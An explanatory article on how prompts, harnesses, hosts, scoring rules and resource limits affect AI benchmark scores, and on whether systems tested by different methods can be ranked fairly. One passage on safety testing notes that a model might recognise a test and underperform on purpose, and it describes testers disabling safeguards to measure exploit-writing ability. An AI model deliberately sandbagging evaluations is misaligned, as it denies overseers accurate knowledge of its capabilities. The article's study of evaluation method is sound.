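# Can one benchmark fairly compare AI systems tested by different methods?

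## What goes into a benchmark score and what makes it valid

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Researchers give the same questions, programming problems or simulated jobs to several AI systems and publish the percentage of tasks each one completes successfully. Developers quote these percentages when they release a model, and buyers and governments use them to judge what a system can do.

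To produce a benchmark score, an evaluator has to write instructions around each question, choose settings, connect the model to software and hardware, and apply a rule that turns its output into a mark. The *elicitation method* is everything the evaluator does to get a system to show what it can do, from the wording of the prompt to the number of attempts. Evaluators often use different methods, even on the same benchmark, so when two systems get different scores, the cause may be the systems or the methods. Whether the comparison is still fair depends on how each score was produced and what the reader wants to conclude from it.

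### From question to percentage

In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, broke down the process in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Its running example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, which is about as simple as a benchmark gets. The questions and options are the same wherever anyone runs it, so differences between runs begin with the prompt.

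Four widely used software libraries run GPQA Diamond, each with its own prompt wording. A template from EleutherAI asks the model to think step by step but doesn't specify an answer format. OpenAI's simple-evals also asks for step-by-step thinking, but it requires the last line to follow a set format and adds a system message (a standing instruction placed before the question) that varies with the model. A second OpenAI library, which accompanies the company's open model gpt-oss, has no system message. The default temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word, is 0 in EleutherAI's library, 0.5 in simple-evals and 1.0 in the gpt-oss library.

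To see whether these choices affect scores, Epoch AI ran gpt-oss under several prompts and temperatures, with its reasoning effort (how much working the model writes out before it answers) set to high. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about twelve of the 198 questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs under one unchanged set-up varied about as much. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a news report on the same work, gives the range without that caveat, as if the settings had changed the score. They may have, but the test was too small to distinguish a real shift of a few points from chance.

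The next layer is the *harness*, the software around a model that builds its context, runs its tools and ends the run. Many sources call it a scaffold. It does little on a multiple-choice question but matters a great deal for agents, systems that work through a task over many steps. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which an agent must repair real faults in published software. Epoch AI found that switching only the harness changed GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11 points and the score of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The agent also needs a working computer environment, which sometimes fails. OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems.

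A score also depends on how evaluators reach the model, which is often over the internet, through its developer or a company that hosts it. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on several open models through different hosts and kept everything else constant. GLM-4.6 scored from around 80% with the best hosts to below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's reading of the chart. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, and others cut answers short. One did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Part of the gap arose because Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after up to three retries, which it does not do for the scores it normally publishes. Still, an outside evaluator who did not investigate the failures would have published a score far below the model's actual ability.

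A *scoring method* turns the model's text output into a mark. For GPQA Diamond, a short program usually searches the text for the chosen letter. Coding benchmarks run the submitted program against a set of tests, and some other benchmarks have a second model grade the answer. The scoring method can affect the mark more than the model's knowledge does. On Epoch AI's public benchmarking hub, two older models, Yi-34B-Chat and open-mistral-7b, have mean scores of 15% and 13% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. These models often failed to put their answers in the form the scoring program requires, and the program gives no credit for answers in any other form.

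Finally, the evaluator has to decide how to combine repeated attempts into a score. Suppose a model attempts a question five times, gets it right twice and chooses the same wrong option the other three times. The same five answers score 40% if the evaluator takes the mean, 100% if any correct attempt earns credit (a metric known as pass@5), and 0% if the majority answer counts. The evaluator also has to choose how many runs to average and how much of the method to publish. In October 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while sixteen runs at Epoch AI averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which ones, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature. By December 2025, however, developers' scores on GPQA Diamond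 matched those from independent runs.

### Level, order and limit

If a system scores 60% on a benchmark, one reader may take the score as an absolute level, meaning that the system solves 60% of tasks of this kind. Another may compare it with a competitor's 50% and take it as a ranking, with the first system better than the second. A third may look at the tasks that no system solved and conclude that current systems cannot do them, which is a claim about an upper limit. People switch between these claims without noticing, but the claims need quite different evidence.

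*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) compares the reasoning from a score to a conclusion to a bridge, with each assumption as one span. Its first case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to measure progress in computer vision. When another group of researchers built a new test set by following the original procedure, well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed intact. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude that claims about ranking are safer to draw from ImageNet than claims about absolute accuracy. This conclusion applies to language models and agents only by analogy, because the ImageNet studies changed the pictures and kept the way of running the models much the same, whereas different prompts and harnesses change how models are run on the same tasks.

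Their other case, on the limits of prediction, is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Research teams used survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict how children would be doing at age 15. All 160 models submitted did badly. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that these scores show such outcomes are unpredictable only if the models were diverse enough, the data were plentiful enough, and the survey recorded the features that matter.

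A language model's failure under one prompt shows only that it fails under that prompt. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, says that results from a prompt that suits a model badly show little about what the model could do with a better one. A single success, however, is enough to show that a system can solve a task, as long as it did so without cheating. The Decoder reports that a coding model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench after a misconfigured environment left each program's later revision history, including the repairs, where the model could read it.

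### When a change of method moves the scores

A new testing method can change every score without changing the ranking, or it can reverse the ranking. The table shows both cases with invented numbers.

| Case | Model | Method 1 | Method 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even shift | A | 60% | 72% | +12 |
| Even shift | B | 50% | 62% | +12 |
| Reversal | A | 60% | 64% | +4 |
| Reversal | B | 50% | 70% | +20 |

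In the even shift, the second method raises both models' scores by the same amount. Comparing A's score under the first method with B's under the second would wrongly put B ahead, 62% to 60%, but using either method for both models puts A ahead by ten points. In the reversal, each method puts a different model clearly ahead.

A *method effect* is variation in scores caused by how they were measured. Both cases have one, and it averages twelve points in each. Only the reversal also involves an *interaction*, which means that the difference between the models changes with the method. An interaction doesn't always reverse the ranking. If B had gained sixteen points and A twelve, A's lead would have shrunk from ten points to six. Most studies of this kind headline how far scores move when the method changes, but that alone doesn't show whether the ranking would hold. Checking the ranking requires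 testing at least two models under both methods.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows how an interaction can arise even from computer memory. Anthropic ran one Claude model with the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out on its own computer. It varied only the computing resources, in six steps. At the strictest step, the system stopped a task as soon as it used more than the benchmark's recommended allowance, and at the loosest there was no cap. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest step to the loosest.

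The rise had two causes. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, fewer tasks crashed but the success rate stayed within the noise, since most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6, because the agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistical task, for example, some models begin by installing a large stack of data-science software, which works with a generous allowance but crashes the task under a tight one before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under both. A tight limit therefore favours models that use less memory. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction across several of its own models but varied in size, which fits the milder kind of interaction. It reports no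 case of two models swapping ranks, and it did not test other companies' models rigorously.

Whether the memory cap is a source of error or part of the test depends on the *object of measurement*, meaning what the score is supposed to describe. If the score is meant to describe the model alone, the cap and the harness are sources of error, and the evaluator should try to cancel out their effects. If it is meant to describe a product that a customer will run on a particular machine, they are part of what is being tested. Anthropic concedes that for agents the line between the model's capability and the behaviour of the infrastructure is blurry. Much of the disagreement over fair comparison arises because people use the same leaderboard with different objects of measurement in mind.

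### Reliability and validity

*Reliability*, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Agents' benchmark scores are less reliable than published tables suggest. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. Most papers report scores from only one run of each task. In this study, a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked, so the gains of 2 or 3 points that papers report as progress may be only noise. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points. One reason, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is that hosts process requests in batches, which introduces randomness that no model setting removes.

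More runs make a score more reliable. More questions reduce the chance that a model did well only because the chosen questions happened to suit it, a concern that Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) raises. Neither corrects an error that recurs in every run. Yi-34B-Chat's 15% on GPQA Diamond is a mean over sixteen runs, and sixteen more would presumably give a similar score. The score is still worthless as a measure of scientific knowledge, because a model that knew nothing and guessed in the required answer format would average 25%.

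This second kind of failure is one of *construct validity*. A construct is a property that a benchmark is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or scientific knowledge. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that property. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the steps from construct to claim with GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right number, and the final claim is about reasoning. Any of these steps can fail. Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what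 it was supposed to, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The standard account of how the links fail comes from educational testing. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) distinguishes two threats. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may reflect something outside the construct, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. This second threat can make a test too hard for some candidates (a history paper that only strong readers can follow) or too easy for others (a music exam on a piece they already know). In AI testing, the strict answer format made GPQA Diamond too hard for Yi-34B-Chat, and the questions will be too easy for a model whose training data included them. Messick counts such method effects as *reliable* variance, so averaging does not remove them.

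He also insists that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of how people interpret and use the scores. If a company's software accepts an answer only in that exact format, the 15% is a fair estimate of how often Yi-34B-Chat would give it a usable right answer to questions like these. But a researcher who wants to know how much science the model has learned should not rely on that figure. The benchmark and the score are the same in both cases, so GPQA Diamond can be called valid or invalid only for a particular interpretation or use of its scores.

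On a rival account, which Freiesleben and Zezulka trace to the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues, validity belongs to the test itself, and a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two accounts are compatible, since one is about what validity is and the other is about how to establish it. Both call for much the same work when comparing AI systems. If the harness causes the difference between two scores, then on either account that difference doesn't show that model A is better than model B.

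### Four views of a fair comparison

Evaluators have no settled practice to follow. The American standards agency NIST opened a draft guide for comment in January 2026, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that evaluators should always score outputs by the same criteria, but that how strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to find out.

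Within that latitude people hold four views:

- Evaluators should run every system by one fixed method, so that whatever difference remains comes from the systems.
- Each system should get the method that suits it best, because a common prompt or harness may bring out one model and hobble another.
- Evaluators should sample many methods and report how much the scores depend on them, as generalizability theory does for human tests.
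- A new method measures something new, so scores obtained by different methods do not belong in one ranking at all.

Part of this disagreement is about purposes, and no experiment will resolve it. The rest depends on facts. One is whether models usually keep the same order when the harness or prompt changes. If they do, one fixed method is good enough for ranking, and the expense of the alternatives is hard to justify. If they don't, a single-method leaderboard may be ranking models by how well they fit the harness. Another is whether different ways of scoring the same answer agree. Holding scoring constant is safe only if the constant rule treats all models alike, and the Yi-34B-Chat example shows that it may not.

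The other two questions go beyond tests of ability. Evaluators also try to measure a model's stated preferences, its traits and how safely it behaves, using whole *instruments* that differ in tasks, elicitation and scoring all at once. One question is whether these instruments agree about the same model. If they don't, the view that a new method measures something new becomes considerably more plausible. The other is whether scores from one method can be converted to the scale of another, like Fahrenheit to Celsius. An even shift like the one in the table would make that easy, while a reversal would rule out any single conversion that works for both models.

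## The case for testing every system by one fixed method

Evaluators who favour one fixed method want any difference between two scores to come from the models, so they give every model the same tasks, harness and scoring method. They don't mind if another method would have raised every score by the same amount, because the ranking would stay the same.

### What cancels and what remains

The argument is easiest to follow if we write each score as a sum of four parts. For model *m* tested by method *h*:

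score(*m*, *h*) = model effect(*m*) + method effect(*h*) + interaction(*m*, *h*) + noise

The method effect is the average score of all the models under that method. The model effect is how far a model stands above or below the others, averaged over the methods. The interaction is whatever a particular pairing adds or takes away beyond those two, and noise is chance variation between runs. Subtracting model B's score from model A's under the same method gives:

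score(A, *h*) − score(B, *h*) = [model effect(A) − model effect(B)] + [interaction(A, *h*) − interaction(B, *h*)] + noise

If a method changes the scores of systems A and B by the same amount, that effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, so the evaluator doesn't need to know its size or cause. If the evaluator tests A by one method and B by another, the difference between the two methods' effects remains in the result.

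More runs will reduce the noise but not the interaction, which recurs in every run. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four configurable harnesses, and their results show how large the interaction can be. The table shows the scores of two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Averaged over the four harnesses, GPT-6 Astra leads by 13.1 points. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how much the gap in each harness differs from that average.

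| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead | Departure from average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 | +21.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 | −4.4 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 | −17.1 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 | +0.4 |

Each row is a fixed-method comparison, and an evaluator who chose OpenHands would have put Claude Opus 5 ahead. That lead is only five tasks and could be due to chance, because Li and colleagues counted one run of each task. But the gap differed by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, which chance is unlikely to explain.

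The same harness rules affected models differently. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block the rest of a run. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most of its commands and does well in PI. OpenHands ends a run when a model keeps repeating the same failing action. Across the study's three benchmarks, this rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command with a required part missing.

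Interactions aren't always this large. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, each of two models had pass rates that differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from chance. If changing the harness barely changes either model's pass rate, the interaction between model and harness can't be large.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a ranking from a fixed method describes the models themselves only if the interaction between model and harness is small compared with the spread between models. They doubt that this holds when models of similar strength work on long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, six leading models fall within 4.9 points of each other under one standard harness, so an interaction of a few points could reorder them. Zhang and colleagues still accept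 a locked harness as one of two valid ways to compare models (the other is to vary the harness deliberately), provided that people read the ranking as specific to that harness.

### Who fixes the method, and what they fix

Few published comparisons of agents have even used a shared harness. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, checked earlier results for nine agent benchmarks and nine models. Only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same harness.

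Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, HAL, runs agents on shared infrastructure, which they call a harness. Any agent can connect through a small programming interface, and the harness then runs it on virtual machines, records every call to the model and adds up the cost. They use the word scaffold for the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. For most benchmarks, they ran the models in a scaffold that earlier researchers had built for that benchmark, so the method is fixed within a benchmark but varies between benchmarks. They also tried a general-purpose scaffold on three benchmarks, where it usually scored lower than the specialised ones.

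A shared method also exposes every model to its faults. Kapoor and colleagues inspected their logs and found that a scaffold supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test tasks among its worked examples, so they discarded the scaffold's results. Other faults interact with the model, affecting some models more than others. AssistantBench, which tests web research, tells every agent not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed this so strictly that they gave no answer even after finding the right information, which lowered their accuracy.

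Epoch AI recommends a fixed harness only for comparing models, and considers a standard one such as mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness for coding tasks, usually good enough. To find out how much the best systems can do, it recommends using leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It warns against customising the harness for each model, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting a harness until the score rises may be fitting it to the test.

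*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes making a fixed harness the default for all comparisons between models. Companies that build agent products could still design their harnesses as they like, since which product works best for a customer is a different question from how the models compare.

Under the proposal, each benchmark keeps its own instructions, tools and environment, because these define what it tests. The setup that connects them to the model would be the same for every model and benchmark. This setup covers how the evaluator calls the model and how the harness stores earlier steps, presents tools and parses the model's requests to use them. Each environment would be a saved version, reset to the same state before each run. Zhu and colleagues suggest smolagents, an open-source agent framework, as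 the reference harness.

They would also standardise measurement, with a small set of shared metrics, a common list of failure types, and a single calibrated judge model to score text answers that need judgement. Evaluators would report correctness, the number of steps, the tokens used (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and the time taken separately. One model would count as strictly better than another only if it did better on every one of these measures.

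Much of the case for a single fixed method comes from comparing existing harnesses. The prompt for BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, is about 200 words long and does little more than set the output format. The smolagents prompt has more than 2,000 words and includes worked examples and a procedure for making and revising plans. Harnesses also differ in how they treat small formatting errors. If a model writes a tool request with a stray comma, a strict harness records a failure, while a lenient one repairs the request and continues.

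Live websites add another difference. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with three questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted twice with identical prompts and tools, once using saved pages and once using the live web. For a question about China's richest billionaire in April 2025, the model correctly answered Zhang Yiming from the saved pages. On the live web, the top search result was an outdated summary that named Zhong Shanshan, and the model repeated that name. In another case, a school's website blocked every request, so the model could not confirm the headmaster's name. The cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such failures are.

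Zhu and colleagues compare their framework to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the air's speed, density and temperature constant to compare two wing shapes. The analogy illustrates well why method effects cancel. It is less helpful for interactions, because the air obeys the same physics for every wing, while a harness consists partly of written instructions, and models have learned to follow them in different ways.

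Zhu and colleagues would let researchers use custom harnesses that keep the standard interfaces, and they expect the scores to remain directly comparable. But two harnesses could share every interface and still give the model quite different planning instructions, which is one of the differences they want to remove.

### How much has to be fixed

An evaluator who uses the same harness for every model must still choose a programming interface, and that choice may affect scores. OpenAI claims gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, according to Epoch AI, and the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own interface and the standard one. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that sending every model the same kind of request could lower some models' scores. Using each developer's preferred interface instead would give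 up part of the fixed method.

The same setting name can mean different things in different systems. Li and colleagues requested high reasoning effort in every harness, but they caution that this may not produce the same amount of thinking in each. Kapoor and colleagues allowed Anthropic's models 4,096 tokens of reasoning at the high setting, but OpenAI does not disclose the reasoning budgets for its settings. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some hosts replace a model with a different version under the same name, without notice.

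Anthropic's experiment on computing resources began when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard, even though it was using the benchmark's recommended allowance of memory and processing power for each task. The scores differed because Anthropic's system guaranteed each task its allowance and shut the task down as soon as it went over, while the leaderboard's host let tasks exceed the allowance temporarily.

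In the six-step experiment that followed, as success rose by 6 points, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the allowance and 0.5% with no cap. In a second experiment, with ten attempts at each of 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. A smaller gain is expected there because those tasks need less memory.

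Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two resource levels for each task: a guaranteed allowance and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. The two should be close enough that scores at each differ only by noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the allowance meets this condition. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points until evaluators document and match these settings.

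That threshold is a rule of thumb drawn from one company's tests. It may be too low for scores based on a single run, which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found could vary by up to 6 points with nothing changed. Testers who matched the settings would also still have to choose which setting to use, and a strict cap favours models that use less memory.

### Models trained inside a harness

A common harness can also be unfair if some of the models were trained in it, or in something like it. In *Polar (2026)*, a small Qwen model solved 34.6% of the test tasks in Qwen Code, the harness made for its own family, and 3.8% in Codex, OpenAI's harness. After reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in Codex, it solved 26.4% there. The same kind of training in Qwen Code added 0.6 points. If Codex were the common harness, the trained model would appear to have improved by 22.6 points, though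 much of what it learned was probably how to use Codex.

Zhu and colleagues reject Claude Code and Codex as common harnesses because a rival's score would partly measure how well it works with software built for another model. A harness that belongs to no developer would avoid this problem, but it can also distort a comparison, as *CoTrace (2026)* found with mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs, the original version of a model solved 34.7% in mini-SWE-agent, a version trained on examples solved 24.7%, and one trained by reinforcement learning solved 36.7%. When each version ran in the harness adopted for it during the project, the scores were 37.3%, 35.0% and 41.0%. The order was the same, but the gap between the original and the version trained on examples fell from 10 points to 2.3.

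CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, HAL's team reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's standard harness and 78% in Claude Code. The team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, so one harness would work for every model. They now think this assumption may no longer hold. One possible reason is that Anthropic tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, though the team is not sure.

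METR (2026) offers evidence against critics' suspicion that its general-purpose harnesses hold models back. METR is a research organisation that estimates models' *time horizons*, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It mostly uses two harnesses, a simple loop called ReAct and a more elaborate one called Triframe. To test the suspicion, METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then resampled the results many times to see which harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what would be expected if the two performed equally well, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

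METR's result is better evidence for general-purpose harnesses than for a single fixed one, because METR compared Claude Code with ReAct and Codex with Triframe. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each model already had the general harness that suited it. METR also notes that its set-up of the two commercial harnesses was still rough. Claude Code made no measurable difference to Opus 4.5's score on METR's tasks but nearly doubled it on CORE-Bench, so the advantage evidently depends on the tasks and on the harness it replaces.

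The newer models in Li and colleagues' study also show no consistent advantage in their own developers' harnesses. Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra on any of the three benchmarks. Claude Code was the best for Claude Opus 5 on two of them, but on Terminal-Bench 4 the model scored 7.9 points lower with it than with OpenHands. This weakens the suspicion that a neutral harness always keeps a model from performing at its best. But the effect of a shared harness still doesn't cancel out, since the two models did best in different harnesses.

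Developers could reduce the problem by training their models in many harnesses. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents (2026)* reports that Moonshot AI varied the harness configuration while training Kimi K3. If every developer did so, no reasonable common harness would be entirely unfamiliar to any model. But Kimi K3's scores still varied widely between harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 4, it solved 28.6% of the tasks in openJiuwen and 11.1% in either OpenHands or PI.

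### When the fixed method gets old

People design a harness around the weaknesses of current models, and later models have different weaknesses. HAL's team suspects this happened with its CORE-Bench harness, whose detailed instructions worked well for weaker models but may get in the way of stronger ones. Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled evaluation to a written exam and argue that a candidate who fails the exam is unlikely to succeed in practice. Opus 4.5 is a counterexample, since it did badly in the standard harness but well in the one Anthropic's customers use.

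Scoring rules also become outdated. When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to expose mistakes in the grading. Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by valid routes that the grader did not recognise. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the team re-marked eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth because its data had gone offline, which raised the model's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. A fixed scoring method would have kept those errors, which would have lowered the strongest models' scores the most.

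Zhu and colleagues answer that a standard can change if each revision gets a version number. Researchers would report every score with its version number, and nobody would directly compare scores across versions. MLPerf, a standard set of tests for computing hardware, already handles its updates this way. Researchers would debate each revision in public and justify it by a documented fault in the old version. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that no organization yet has the authority to run such a process for agents.

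Results from different versions of a benchmark are easier to compare if evaluators retest older models. METR (2026) did this in January, when it released version 1.1 of its time-horizon estimates with more tasks and new infrastructure. It updated the estimates for many models, and most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals, so readers could see that the new version had not overturned the earlier results.

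However, retesting costs money. The 21,730 runs in Princeton University's *HAL* cost about $40,000, and Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because they expected that test alone to cost about $20,000. The HAL team has since paused adding new models to the leaderboard and has been considering harnesses suited to particular models. If new models keep needing new harnesses, the fixed method will have to change often, and each time evaluators will have to pay to retest older models or stop comparing them with new ones.

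## The case for testing each system by the method that suits it

Some evaluators think equal treatment means giving each system an equal chance to show what it can do. A model may have learned to rely on tools, memory or instructions that a shared test harness leaves out. These evaluators would run each system with the setup its developer trained it to use and its customers use, and compare the results.

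Driving examiners apply the same principle when they let drivers wear their own glasses for the eyesight test. They want to know whether each driver can see the road. If everyone had to wear the same pair, the results would mostly show whose eyes suited the lenses.

The method that suits a system may be its native one, which the developer trained it for and sells, or the best one anyone has found. These can differ: in Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 did worse on Terminal-Bench 4 in Claude Code, its own developer's harness, than in OpenHands. A company deciding whether to buy Claude Code needs the Claude Code score, while a researcher who wants to know how much the model can do needs the higher one.

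A best-method comparison uses each model's highest score:

best(*m*) = the highest score(*m*, *h*) among the methods *h* that the evaluator tried

On Li and colleagues' 63 tasks, Claude Opus 5 did best in the OpenHands harness, where it solved 36, and GPT-6 Astra did best in PI, where it solved 38. If each system is scored in its best harness, GPT-6 Astra leads by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 13.1 when scores are averaged over the four configurable harnesses. The choice of scoring rule therefore makes a large difference to the size of the lead, even on the same data.

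### Why safety tests need the best score

The argument is stronger when a developer claims that its model *cannot* do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer system. That claim covers every method a malicious user might try, so one successful method refutes it. Suppose a model succeeds at 2% of attacks in one harness, 4% in another and 60% in a third. The average is 22%, but an attacker who finds the third harness can succeed 60% of the time.

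Failure in the first two harnesses is as weak evidence of the model's limits as failure under an unsuitable prompt, a problem the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about. METR checked its general-purpose harnesses against Claude Code and Codex to guard against this kind of mistake.

A safety test may also have to remove parts of the product. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes tests on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI switched off the safeguards in customers' versions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The released version refuses to write such attacks, so testing it would mostly have measured refusals. Removing the safeguards departs from the principle of testing a system as its customers use it, but the evaluator wants to know what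 would happen if someone got round them.

Repeated attempts matter too, because an attacker can often try again easily. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four. If GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of success had been 55.9% on every task and its attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four (1 − 0.441⁴). It solved far fewer, so it must have kept failing on many of the same tasks. A different prompt or harness might help with those, but more attempts by the same method probably wouldn't help much.

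An evaluator's best score is therefore only a lower bound on what the best possible method would achieve. Someone may discover a better harness after the model is released. A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which a better harness would not necessarily prevent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation and on deliberate underperformance.

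Taking the highest of several scores can also overstate ability, because the highest score is often partly luck. Safety evaluators have reason to tolerate some overstatement. If they overestimate a dangerous ability, the developer takes precautions it didn't need, but if they underestimate it, the developer may release a model it should have held back. Buyers comparing two products have no such reason to prefer overestimates.

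### How two settings tripled a score

In 2026 OpenAI and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, disagreed publicly about how to test models on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to explore each game, work out its goal and plan how to reach it.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, then squares the result:

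level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. The Decoder reported at the launch in March that the baseline was the action count of the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize described it in September as the median among players who completed the level.

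At the launch, ARC Prize barred custom harnesses from the official leaderboard and gave every model the same system prompt. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence without the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task. This distinction mattered in a trial with Duke University, where Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

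In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness. Claude Opus 5 then set a record of 30.2%. OpenAI looked at its model's attempts and concluded that much of the trouble came from the harness (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). It changed how the harness handled the model's reasoning and history.

*Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. Before each move, GPT-5.6 Sol writes out its reasoning, which may include a guess about the rules and a plan for the next ten moves. The official harness deleted this reasoning once the model had acted. On its next turn, the model received its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again. OpenAI used its Responses API, a newer programming interface, and sent the identifier of the previous response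 with each request so that the interface would restore the earlier reasoning.

With *compaction*, the software summarises the conversation when it gets too long, and the model continues from the summary. The official harness instead dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model could lose the moves in which it had discovered how a game worked. The model also spent much of the run with a nearly full context, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance.

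With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Neither setting gave the model any information about the games. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use both settings because it trains its models to work this way and deploys them this way in ChatGPT and Codex.

ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet partly agreed. In a reply included in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were available to all of a provider's customers and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers raised "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if evaluators clearly reported the settings and the cost.

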